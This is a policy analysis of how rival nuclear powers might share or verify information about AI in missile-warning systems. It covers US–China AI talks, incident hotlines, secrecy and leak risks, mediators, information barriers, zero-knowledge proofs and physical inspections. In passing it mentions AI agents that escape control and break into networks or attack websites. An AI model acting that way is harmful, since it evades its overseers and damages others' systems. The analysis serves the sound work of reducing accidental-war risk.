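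Participants proposed four groups of confidence-building measures: promises to limit AI in certain military systems, shared standards for safety and testing, better communication in a crisis, and more education and knowledge sharing. The study arranges the measures by how much effort and cooperation they need. For communication, the easiest example is an ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident, and the hardest is a hotline on which the American, Russian and Chinese presidents could discuss one. The testing examples range from an official's promise to follow internal standards to a multilateral agreement with inspections. One idea, a norm against corrupting the data that safety-critical systems depend on, needs no disclosure.

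The participants saw reasons both for and against sharing test methods. They feared that rivals would skip tests in a rush to install AI, and better testing abroad would make a mistaken launch less likely. But it would also help an adversary build a better military system. The technical participants thought that countries could agree on common standards without revealing sensitive methods. For example, two governments could agree on how to measure a false-alarm rate without exchanging the results. Each would know that the other had a sound way to find faults in its own system, but not whether the other had used it.

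The study records almost only American views. Wehsener and colleagues wanted Chinese and Russian perspectives, but found that both governments had largely avoided discussing how emerging technologies might affect nuclear deterrence.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States have since begun a government dialogue on AI. Their presidents agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a paper from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November.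 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans for the dialogue, including exchanges on testing advanced models before release and a direct line for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the line was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place.

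Even a working channel might not carry news of a false missile warning. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the first session, are responsible for economic policy, not satellites or nuclear forces. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions are whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Most examples in public discussion involve AI agents that break into computer networks.

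An error inside one government's own assessment is a harder case, because that government may not want to admit it and the other may never know to ask about it. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. A useful definition of "incident" would have to include such errors.

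The official US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 failed partly because the two countries sent different kinds of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. An exchange about warning systems would need officers and engineers from both countries who know how the systems work, but these are the people governments least want a rival to question.

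### Talks among the nuclear powers

Officials who do deal with nuclear weapons have met less often. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the most recent US–China talks on nuclear arms control were in November 2023, and that Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. American and Russian officials met three times on strategic stability under President Biden before Washington broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. In 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly on the sidelines of larger meetings to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. The dialogue that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen could bring these separate talks together, but their statement laid out no steps.

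The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have also consulted one another since 2009 through the P5 process. Their 2015 glossary of nuclear terms, which China coordinated, may be a better model for AI than their better-known January 2022 statement on nuclear war. They could jointly define terms such as "human control" and "decision support" without any state having to describe its own system. The group includes France and Britain, whose systems are closely tied to American ones, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. There is no public sign that the five have exchanged information about warning software.

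### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The American think tank Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In September 2026, two participants published proposals ahead of the summit in Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own.

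Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Like the alarm notices in the table, such a call has the advantage of revealing almost nothing about either side's software. But it works only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

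A written notice would avoid part of this problem, since the duty officer who receives it only has to pass it on. Sending one is harder, because a Chinese officer who needed the leadership's permission to report a false alarm could not do so within a missile's flight time. The two governments could approve a short standard message in advance and let a duty officer send it when certain conditions are met. China's leaders would have to give a fairly junior officer a little authority, and Freeman's account suggests that they would resist.

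Neither government has endorsed the proposals. China at least has an obvious office to handle the subject, since its Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, responsibility is spread among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### The same fact can cost one side more

Two governments that exchange the same facts may take on different risks. In an example with invented numbers, each tells the other how many officers must confirm an alert. Each had assumed a 50% chance that the other would launch its land-based missiles before an attack landed, but now works out that the other could not. The attack would destroy 90% of the land-based warheads and none of those at sea.

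| | Larger force | Smaller force |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on land | 400 | 300 |
| Warheads at sea | 600 | 40 |
| Warheads the attacker expects to face before the disclosure | 820 | 205 |
| Warheads the attacker expects to face after it | 640 | 70 |
| Loss | 22% | 66% |

After both states disclose the same fact, the larger force still has more than enough to deter an attack, while the smaller one has lost two-thirds of the retaliation that its rival feared. A state with few sensors also risks more from the same disclosure. If both states say that they wait for a radar to confirm a satellite's report, an attacker might have to disable a dozen radars in one country but only two in the other.

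Chinese experts have long reasoned this way. Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua University, has argued that ambiguity about a country's forces helps protect a small arsenal from attack. At Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, Chinese diplomats have treated openness about intentions and policy as more important than openness about numbers. This fits both China's willingness to join Biden in a statement about human control and its silence about how its warning system works.

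Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, its officials ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own. China has traditionally said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join arms control. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen. At the same meeting, Xi called for open channels and mechanisms to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. China may therefore be more willing to share notices of incidents than information about its forces.

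The argument from weakness gets less convincing as China's arsenal grows. By recent public estimates, the country has more than 600 warheads, several times as many as when Li first made the argument. A rival may also respond to secrecy by assuming the worst and adding weapons, which leaves the smaller force no safer.

Russia has a large arsenal and different reasons for withholding this information. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, lists unpredictability about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response among the principles of deterrence. It also says that Russia might use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable" data on a missile attack. A foreign government would want to know what makes data reliable, including whether two kinds of sensor must detect the attack and whether software can make the judgment. But any answer would make Russia more predictable. Moscow also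 links the subject to its other disputes with Washington. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected an American proposal to discuss nuclear arms control separately from the war in Ukraine.

American officials talk more warmly about openness. Bessent justified the channel with China as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. They mostly worry about losing a technological lead or having to make concessions in return for cooperation. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose a simple system of incident notices and expect Americans to object that China will demand concessions for joining, as it has with earlier arrangements. The researchers think this is less likely if both countries have roughly as much at stake. That may be the case for AI agents that escape control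 and attack websites, since both countries have many websites, but it is much less so for missile warning.

Governments could make up for the difference by exchanging information that is not equivalent. The United States might describe its fallback procedures in return for a Chinese promise to report serious false alarms. American legislators might object that the United States was giving more than it got, but it has less to lose, partly because so much about its system is already public. The state with the smaller arsenal may also have more to gain. If a rival would strike first only because it feared a hasty launch, reassuring that rival protects the state with fewer weapons to spare.

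### Secrecy laws and shared systems

Officials who want to share a fact may lack the legal power to do so. Wehsener and colleagues note that French law allows documents on nuclear weapons to stay classified indefinitely. American policy on releasing classified military information normally requires the recipient to protect it about as well as the United States would. An ally can meet that test, but a rival's promise to protect American secrets doesn't help, because the rival is the one they are being kept from. Officials can make exceptions, but someone senior has to take responsibility for each one.

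Congress had to change the law before the United States could exchange certain secret nuclear data with Russia, and it did so in 1994. That was not enough, because the following year Russia broke off talks on an agreement to protect the data.

The facts in the first few rows of the table would raise fewer legal problems. A government can often write an unclassified summary of a secret procedure, such as "a person reviews every conflict between sensors". Lawyers could clear a standard incident notice once, and the government could then reuse it.

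Systems shared with allies are another constraint. If the United States told Russia how it handles conflicting radar and satellite data, it would also reveal how much weight it gives to the British radar at Fylingdales. Britain would expect a say in that disclosure, and might ask why the United States had told Russia things it had not told Britain.

China could face the same difficulty. In October 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, so a Chinese disclosure to Washington might expose Russian technology. It is not publicly known how much of the Russian design China adopted. Again, the safest facts to share are about a state's own procedures, because they reveal less about another country's equipment.

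### False claims and leaks

A government can lie with less risk in private than in public, because its own legislators and journalists do not hear the claim, and neither do the officers who would know that it is untrue. Such a lie might begin with a suggestion like one from the tabletop exercise, where some players proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development. That message would have been honest if they had taken the systems out of service, but misleading if they had kept them switched on during the crisis, which participants were also willing to do.

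A government that lies in a private disclosure may never find out that the recipient's spies caught the lie. If Washington learned from an agent in Moscow that a Russian statement was false, it could hardly complain without putting the agent at risk. It would stop believing Russian statements, and Russia would go on making them. This is a reason to prefer claims that a rival can compare with something it sees openly, such as bombers returning to normal readiness after a notice.

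Even a false claim can be useful to the recipient if several people have to maintain it, because their answers may expose it. An officer who answers questions about a fallback procedure at four meetings in two years has to keep the story consistent, and engineers tend to notice when an answer makes no technical sense. This is not verification, and a careful state could prepare its officials well.

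Leaks, by contrast, do the most harm when the disclosure is true. Suppose that each government given a secret has a 5% chance of leaking it in any year. If one government has it, it has about a 60% chance of staying secret for ten years. If four governments have it, as in an exchange among the five recognised nuclear powers, the chance falls to about 13%. Talks between two countries are therefore better for sharing sensitive facts, while the larger group is better suited to work on glossaries and common definitions.

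Disclosed information can also remain sensitive after the good relations that justified sharing it have ended. A radar gap might last 20 years, for example, when the improvement in relations might last only three. Information that soon goes out of date is safer to share. Details of a recent false alarm lose most of their value to an attacker once engineers have fixed the cause, and test results matter less after the state replaces the software.

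### Can private talks keep up with AI?

Some features of AI make information exchanges harder than they were for missile launches. War on the Rocks points out that AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they can do. States are also unwilling to accept limits they might regret, because AI is changing quickly and nobody knows how much military advantage it will bring. The article concludes that confidence-building measures are more realistic than arms control, since they leave both sides free to innovate.

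That freedom does more to solve the problem of limits than the problem of disclosure. A government that doesn't know how valuable its software will be in five years cannot easily judge the value of a fact about it today, so it will tend to keep the fact secret in case it matters. Rapid change also makes descriptions go out of date. A state might truthfully report in January that it uses no machine learning to assess attacks, then install some in June. Unless it had also promised to report changes, its rival would be relying on a statement that was no longer true. Notices of incidents and updates stay useful longer than descriptions because they are designed for systems that change.

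War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself and distract governments from the measures' purpose. The US–China dialogue is open to this criticism. By late November 2026 it had produced an agreement to build a channel and a plan for another meeting. After Shenzhen, Bessent described an understanding on keeping people involved in major military operations, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

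An exchange that depends on regular meetings is likely to stop when relations are worst and a false alarm is most dangerous. China has called off talks in anger over Taiwan, and the United States has done the same over Ukraine. Xi would reply that talking has a value of its own, and he said in Shenzhen that there was hope for peace as long as dialogue continued. He is right to the extent that officers who have met before may trust each other slightly more in a crisis.

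An automatic exchange is more likely to survive. The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already pass on launch notices around the clock, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. They could add notices of serious false alarms caused by software without creating a new office. China and the United States would have to build an equivalent, and could start by sending each other test messages every day.

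Either side could still stop sharing information, as Russia did in 2023 with information on its armed forces that it had shared under a European agreement called the Vienna Document. War on the Rocks suggests that such departures from expected behaviour can themselves be a warning. If one side's daily messages stopped, the other would know within a day that something had changed and could ask why.

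## Could a third party or a technical protocol check claims without exposing the system?

In a private exchange, each state gives its secrets to the government most likely to exploit them, and that government can seldom check whether they are true. Third-party-mediated disclosure aims to solve both problems by having a body that both sides trust receive the secret, check a claim against it and pass on only its conclusion. The rival might learn that an officer sees every alert before it reaches the leader, but not where the officer works or what the screen shows. Some engineers want a device or a mathematical protocol to do the checking, so that nobody outside the state ever holds the secret. Either approach would reduce the security a state loses by accepting checks, and the size of that loss can decide whether a treaty is possible.

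### How an international body keeps secrets

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government has information useful to others but fears revealing it. For example, publishing satellite pictures of a rival's illegal reactor would show how good a state's satellites are. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can ease the dilemma by analysing and acting on secret information without spreading it.

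The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), its inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991 because they had little means of finding undeclared sites. The agency then became better at keeping its members' intelligence secret. In a 2019 article, Carnegie and Carson found that this led governments to share more intelligence and that fewer suspected nuclear facilities followed. The agency was also gaining wider inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better secrecy.

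In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, showed its governing board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused an inspection and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could act because Washington had trusted it with the pictures, but Blix had to show them to make his case. A mediator for nuclear warning would have to persuade a frightened government by sharing only its conclusion, without the evidence behind it.

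In that case a government informed on someone else, whereas a state that let a mediator check its warning system would hand over secrets about itself. States already do this in the IAEA's routine inspections. They report their nuclear material, and inspectors check the reports with visits, cameras and seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the number of seals at more than 23,000. The agency keeps the details confidential and publishes yearly conclusions. If a state considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, it can insist that the agency study the documents on the state's premises. It can also reject individual inspectors.

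Both rules would suit a warning system, but a leak from a warning centre could help an enemy plan a first strike, while one from a civilian plant mostly harms a company.

### Who could do the job?

No existing body has a mandate to check warning software. The table compares three candidates.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International agency, such as the IAEA or a new body | Established rules for inspections and confidentiality | Rival governments sit on its board and supply its staff |
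| Neutral state | Few people need access | Its own intelligence service, or someone else's, may be watching |
| Panel of experts chosen by both sides | Members can understand the software | The best qualified have usually worked for one of the governments |

The IAEA has expertise in nuclear material but almost none in missile warning. Nuclear-armed states might also object if IAEA staff from countries without nuclear weapons learned how to attack a command system.

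Neutral states have long carried messages between enemies, and Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. But spies can still operate in neutral countries. For decades the CIA secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG, at first together with West German intelligence. Governments around the world bought its encryption machines partly because Switzerland was neutral, and the two services could read many of their messages.

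A jointly chosen panel faces a simpler objection, which is that Moscow's nominees, whether Russians or others Moscow trusted, would see American secrets. If they could see only what both governments had agreed to release, there would be little need for them to be experts.

Any mediator that holds secrets from several states becomes a target for espionage. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them preparing to hack the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted phone calls of the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei. The CIA also infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which gave Saddam Hussein a real reason to obstruct them. Better security would reduce the risk of a mediator leaking secrets, but withholding the secrets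 from it would eliminate that risk.

Governments may not want a mediator. In November 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China had offered to discuss nuclear transparency as an easier alternative to full strategic talks (Razdan, Seth and colleagues, 2026). Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian security analyst, told Lenta.ru (2026) that he did not believe it, because Beijing had never shown interest in the subject. He added that nobody was ready for serious transparency about AI in nuclear forces. Technical methods can remove one legitimate reason for refusing, the risk of exposing the system, but they cannot make governments willing to use them.

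### Information barriers

An information barrier is equipment or a procedure that processes secret data and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Weapons laboratories developed these barriers so inspectors could confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

Inspectors used a simpler method under the 1987 INF Treaty to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their neutron patterns differed, and the inspectors needed to know little else.

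From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on barriers for more sensitive objects. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed Russian specialists a system that measured a plutonium weapon component inside a closed container. It checked the measurements against six agreed properties, including the amount and grade of the plutonium, and displayed only red or green lights. The equipment worked, but the governments never put it into service.

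Both sides still have to trust the information barrier. The host (the state that owns the warhead) fears that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. Britain and Norway, which built a barrier together from 2007, proposed making several identical units. The inspectors would choose some at random for use and take others home to dismantle. If the host rigged every unit, it would probably get caught, and if it rigged only a few, the inspectors would probably choose unrigged ones for use.

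The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy trained a neural network to recognise warheads from deliberately obscured radiation signals. They complained that existing methods rely on complex barriers developed by British, American and Russian laboratories. Hiverlab's *China Launches First AI Nuke Detector for Warhead Verification* adds that the two sides would code and train the software together and seal it before the test. Joint coding makes crude cheating harder, but a trained network is difficult to inspect for hidden behaviour even when both sides have the whole file.

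### A proof that gives nothing away

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a warhead check in the journal *Nature* that does not need a trusted computer. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a branch of cryptography in which one person convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The inspector wants to know whether a warhead matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. With invented numbers, the check works like this:

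1. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares two sets of neutron detectors that already contain some counts. If 300 neutrons would reach a detector behind a dense part of a genuine warhead, the host preloads 700. Behind a thinner part that lets 800 through, it preloads 200.
2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test.
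3. A neutron beam passes through both warheads and adds to the counts.
4. The inspector reads the detectors. If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

Suppose the second warhead is a fake, and the host has preloaded one set of detectors to compensate. The inspector has a 50% chance of putting that set behind the genuine warhead, where it gives visibly wrong readings. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, a cheating host has about one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection.

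The 2014 paper reported tests of the idea in computer simulations. Two years later a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested it in a laboratory on small cubes of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead. No arms control agreement uses the method yet.

Zero-knowledge proofs can apply directly to software. A state could publish a cryptographic commitment to a model, which fixes the model without revealing it, and then prove that this model had given certain answers to certain test cases. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, produced such a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A program that weighs a few dozen features of a missile track is far smaller, so computing power would not be the main obstacle to checking it this way.

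### Computing a joint answer from private data

In February 2009 a working American communications satellite collided with a dead Russian one. Satellite operators know their own orbits more precisely than anyone else, and could predict such collisions better if they pooled their data. But many consider precise orbits secret. A 2014 RAND study proposed that operators use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate an answer together without showing each other their data.

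Suppose one coordinate of a satellite's position is 7,042. Its operator splits the number into three random-looking pieces, such as 2,915, 9,460 and −5,333, which add up to 7,042. Three computers run by different organisations each receive one piece. No single piece reveals anything about the position. The operator of a second satellite does the same. The computers then calculate with the pieces and combine only the final result, the probability of a collision.

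Estonian researchers and a team that included someone who had worked on the RAND study both built prototypes, which worked on individual pairs of satellites. Ten thousand satellites make about 50 million pairs. Real systems can discard most of these with little computation, because many orbits never come close, but the prototypes were far from a working traffic service. In the meantime, several large commercial operators founded the Space Data Association as a mediator that collects their data in one place and warns them of close approaches.

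Two nuclear powers could use secure computation to check whether their warning systems had detected the same launch. The abandoned data exchange center in Moscow would have shared each side's detections openly, whereas this method would release only "match" or "no match". But each government could still combine that answer with its own data to infer something about the other's system. If Russia detected a launch and the answer was "no match", it would learn that the American system had missed the launch or disagreed about it.

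It also cannot verify that the data is true. A satellite operator has good reason to be honest, because entering a false orbit endangers its own satellite, but a state about to attack gains by entering false data.

### A hypothetical check on an assessment model

A combination of these methods could test warning software. Suppose state A uses a machine-learning model to sort real missile tracks from false ones, and state B fears the model will mistake sunlight for an attack. The two states agree on a mediator and a standard.

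1. State A publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the model.
2. The mediator writes a secret set of 3,000 simulated false alarms and 300 simulated launches, and publishes a fingerprint of that set so that nobody can later accuse it of changing the questions.
3. In state A's own facility, the mediator chooses one of several identical computers at random and takes another away to examine.
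4. The chosen computer, which has no outside connection, confirms that the model matches the published fingerprint and runs the test.
5. An information barrier shows a green light if the results meet the standard and a red one if they do not.
6. State A destroys the computer's memory. The mediator never reuses the test set, because state A may have copied it.

The simulated launches are necessary because a model that dismissed every track as false would otherwise get a perfect score.

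A green light would prove that the file with that fingerprint met the standard on those cases. If the standard allowed no mistakes on the 3,000 false alarms, state B could be 95% confident that the model misreads fewer than about one in 1,000 alarms of the same kind. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 potential missile events a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still mean six or seven mistakes a month for people or other sensors to catch.

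An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, which could in principle serve as the passing standard for a test. But tests cannot establish very small probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a model misreads fewer than one alarm in a million, the mediator would need to test it on about three million varied cases without finding a mistake. Even then, the mediator would have measured only the model's errors, while an accidental launch also depends on sensors, officers and a leader.

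Passing the test would reveal a little about the system, because it would show that the alert threshold was not below a certain level, much as a rounded false-alarm rate would. Repeated tests could reveal much more. In the earlier example with invented scores, if the threshold lay between 2 and 4, eight tests that each halved the remaining range would locate it to within 0.01. The two states would therefore have to limit the number of tests and keep state B from choosing the cases.

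The mediator would also have trouble writing the test cases. To imitate sunlight on clouds as an American satellite records it, the mediator would need to know the satellite's resolution and noise, which are among the details the test is supposed to protect. The mediator could instead describe each event by physical facts, such as the sun's angle and the cloud's height, and let software inside the barrier convert the description into sensor data. But State A would have to supply that software, and could write it to make hard cases easy.

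### What a green light would leave out

Above all, state B could not tell from the test whether the model that passed was the one in service. State A could test a carefully built model and install a hastily built one. In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks that half of 200 states have sound models, and 96 of the 100 sound models pass. If the 100 unsound states test the models they use, only four pass, so a pass raises the rival's confidence that a state's model is sound from 50% to 96%. If half of the unsound states instead submit a better model and pass, along with two of the rest, the rival's confidence rises only to 65%.

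The warhead protocol has the same weakness, since the inspector needs a genuine reference warhead. Glaser and his colleagues suggested choosing one at random from a deployed missile, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences. A mediator could arrive at a warning centre at short notice, choose a computer that was in use and take its fingerprint. But engineers can replace a file in minutes, and state A would have to let the mediator into the building.

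Another option is a chip that reports the fingerprint of the software a computer is running. Ordinary computers already contain similar chips. State B would have to trust the chip, and state A would have to accept a device inside its warning network that sends messages to outsiders. A cautious security officer would refuse because an intruder could use the same connection.

The model is also only one part of the system. Even a perfect model would not have prevented the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from test software and a faulty computer.

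Testing the model also doesn't show whether people heed its limits. Officials in both countries have reason to care about this. Actualno (2026), a Bulgarian outlet drawing on the New York Times, reports that Chinese researchers also warn that commanders might trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. A mediator could slip simulated false alarms into officers' training sessions and report only whether the officers rejected an agreed share of them. But officers in a simulator know that no missiles are coming, so they may be calmer and more sceptical than on duty.

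A mediator could give a more modest verdict on the state's own testing. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes regular American tests of the nuclear command system, including simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. The quantitative results are secret, and it is unclear how officials would measure the reliability of AI. The mediator could confirm that a state had tested a new model before installing it, and that an independent office had signed the result, without learning the score. This would prove less than the hypothetical check but would be much easier to arrange.

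### What research on AI agreements offers

Researchers have studied how states might verify a treaty on AI, mostly with the largest models in mind. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame. His argument depends on AI development using thousands of specialised chips. The preparations he recommends include a private, secure and affordable way to check hardware once inspectors have access to it.

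He and several colleagues took the idea further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. They caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

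Most of this work is poorly suited to nuclear warning. Verifying a treaty on the largest models can start with finding huge data centres, which need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A program that sorts missile tracks could run on an ordinary computer in a locked room, so counting chips or measuring power use would reveal nothing about it. Continuous monitoring would also need a connection out of a network that its owner deliberately isolated.

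*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspections are not an easy substitute because an inspector at a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted, whereas one at a uranium plant can measure how enriched the uranium is. The paper therefore recommends chips that enforce the rules themselves. Fujimoto and Benz similarly argue that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements used in nuclear verification, which experts can check against objective standards. They add that techniques for reading what a neural network has learned are still too immature to settle a dispute.

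*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require states to switch off hardware whose compliance could not be verified, with on-site inspectors confirming the shutdown. No nuclear power would switch off its missile warning systems under that rule. The draft also suggests giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on technical monitoring there. The opposite may be safer for a warning centre, because a short visit by an inspector is easier to control than a foreign device that stays on the network.

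Four of the methods could still work in a classified, isolated system. Fingerprints need no connection, and an inspector can check a seal by eye. A barrier can run on a computer that never leaves the building. People can also report violations, though a state that treats such reports as treason would discourage its officers from making them. All four methods require some access, but not continuous outside monitoring.

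The draft treaty's commentary mentions a useful precedent, the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. This let each side check the other's missiles without entering its design offices. The equivalent for warning software might be a full log of a joint exercise run on invented data. The log would show how each side's software and officers behaved together, but only on that day and in those cases.

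### Checking the wires

A claim that launch systems are separated from AI may be easier to check than a claim about an AI model. In the weeks around the Shenzhen summit, the Russian outlet Pravda.ru proposed physically isolating launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI, and letting intelligence data reach command centres only through one-way "data diodes" with human operators. It also mentioned analog fuses and mechanical devices that need two keys.

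The origin of these proposals is unclear. Pravda.ru cites the South China Morning Post for the talks among the three governments but does not say who proposed the safeguards. Its Portuguese edition, in *Rússia, China e EUA discutem controle humano sobre armas nucleares*, attributes the discussion of new ways to verify them to unnamed "diplomats and engineers". Razdan and colleagues, who reported on the talks for the South China Morning Post, relied on unnamed sources who described working groups on AI in critical weapons systems. Their report focuses on a possible pledge.

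These ideas are much older than the summit. American Minuteman crews have long needed two officers to turn their keys together. Engineers use data diodes to protect power stations and secret networks. In a typical diode, one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no data can travel back.

The protection a diode gives depends on its direction. In guidance from 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised nuclear power plants to let data flow only outwards from their most critical systems, so that an intruder could not send anything in. In the arrangement that Pravda.ru describes, intelligence flows the other way, in to the commanders. This would stop an AI program from reading the command system or receiving replies from it, but it would not stop false data from arriving, so the human operator at the receiving end would be the only protection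 against it. Every false alarm from 1979 to 1983 could have passed through such a diode, because warnings are supposed to travel in that direction.

Inspectors could verify a good deal without seeing any weights, thresholds or data. They could trace the cables from a cabinet, confirm that a data diode has no return path, and seal the door, then check on a later visit whether anyone had broken the seal. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a state under inspection cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to rooms that they choose at random.

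| Claim | What inspectors would examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No link connects analytical AI to the equipment that sends launch orders | Cables, cabinets and seals | A hidden link, or a person carrying a memory stick |
| Data reaches the command centre through a one-way link | The diode and its seal | False data flowing in the permitted direction |
| Satellite and radar reports reach officers through separate computers | The wiring from each receiver to its screen | The same faulty software on both computers |
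| The assessment model meets an agreed standard | Pass or fail from a sealed test | A different model in service |

Separating satellite and radar data has attracted less attention than separating launch systems, but it would do more to prevent a false warning because it removes the shared computer that can defeat the two-sensor rule. If this separation were disclosed, an attacker would learn only that there are two paths to disrupt, which it would probably assume already.

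In a South China Morning Post opinion piece before the summit, retired Chinese colonel Zhou Bo (2026) proposed that the leaders ban fully autonomous algorithms from starting a nuclear strike, restrict AI to a supporting role in assessing threats, and develop common standards for protecting command systems against cyberattack. Inspectors could partly check the ban by confirming that no wire connects the software to the launch equipment. The restriction to a supporting role is much harder to check, because a program without such a connection can still dominate a decision if everyone believes the number it produces.

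Physical checks also have the weakness that the IAEA discovered in Iraq, which is that inspectors can verify what a state declares but can't rule out what it hides. They can confirm that a declared cable carries data in only one direction, but they can't prove that nobody has laid another cable. Wireless links are even harder to rule out. A visit to a command centre also shows inspectors its location, how to get in and roughly how many people work there. In a state with few command sites, this may be the most dangerous information to reveal.

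Inspectors might avoid some of this without entering the centre. They could choose diodes and cabinets at random from a factory batch, examine them on neutral ground and seal them before the state installs them. A year later, the inspectors could pick a few by serial number for the state to bring back, and check their seals. If the seals were intact, the inspectors would know that the devices were sound and nobody had opened them, but would have only the state's word that the devices had been connected to anything during the year.
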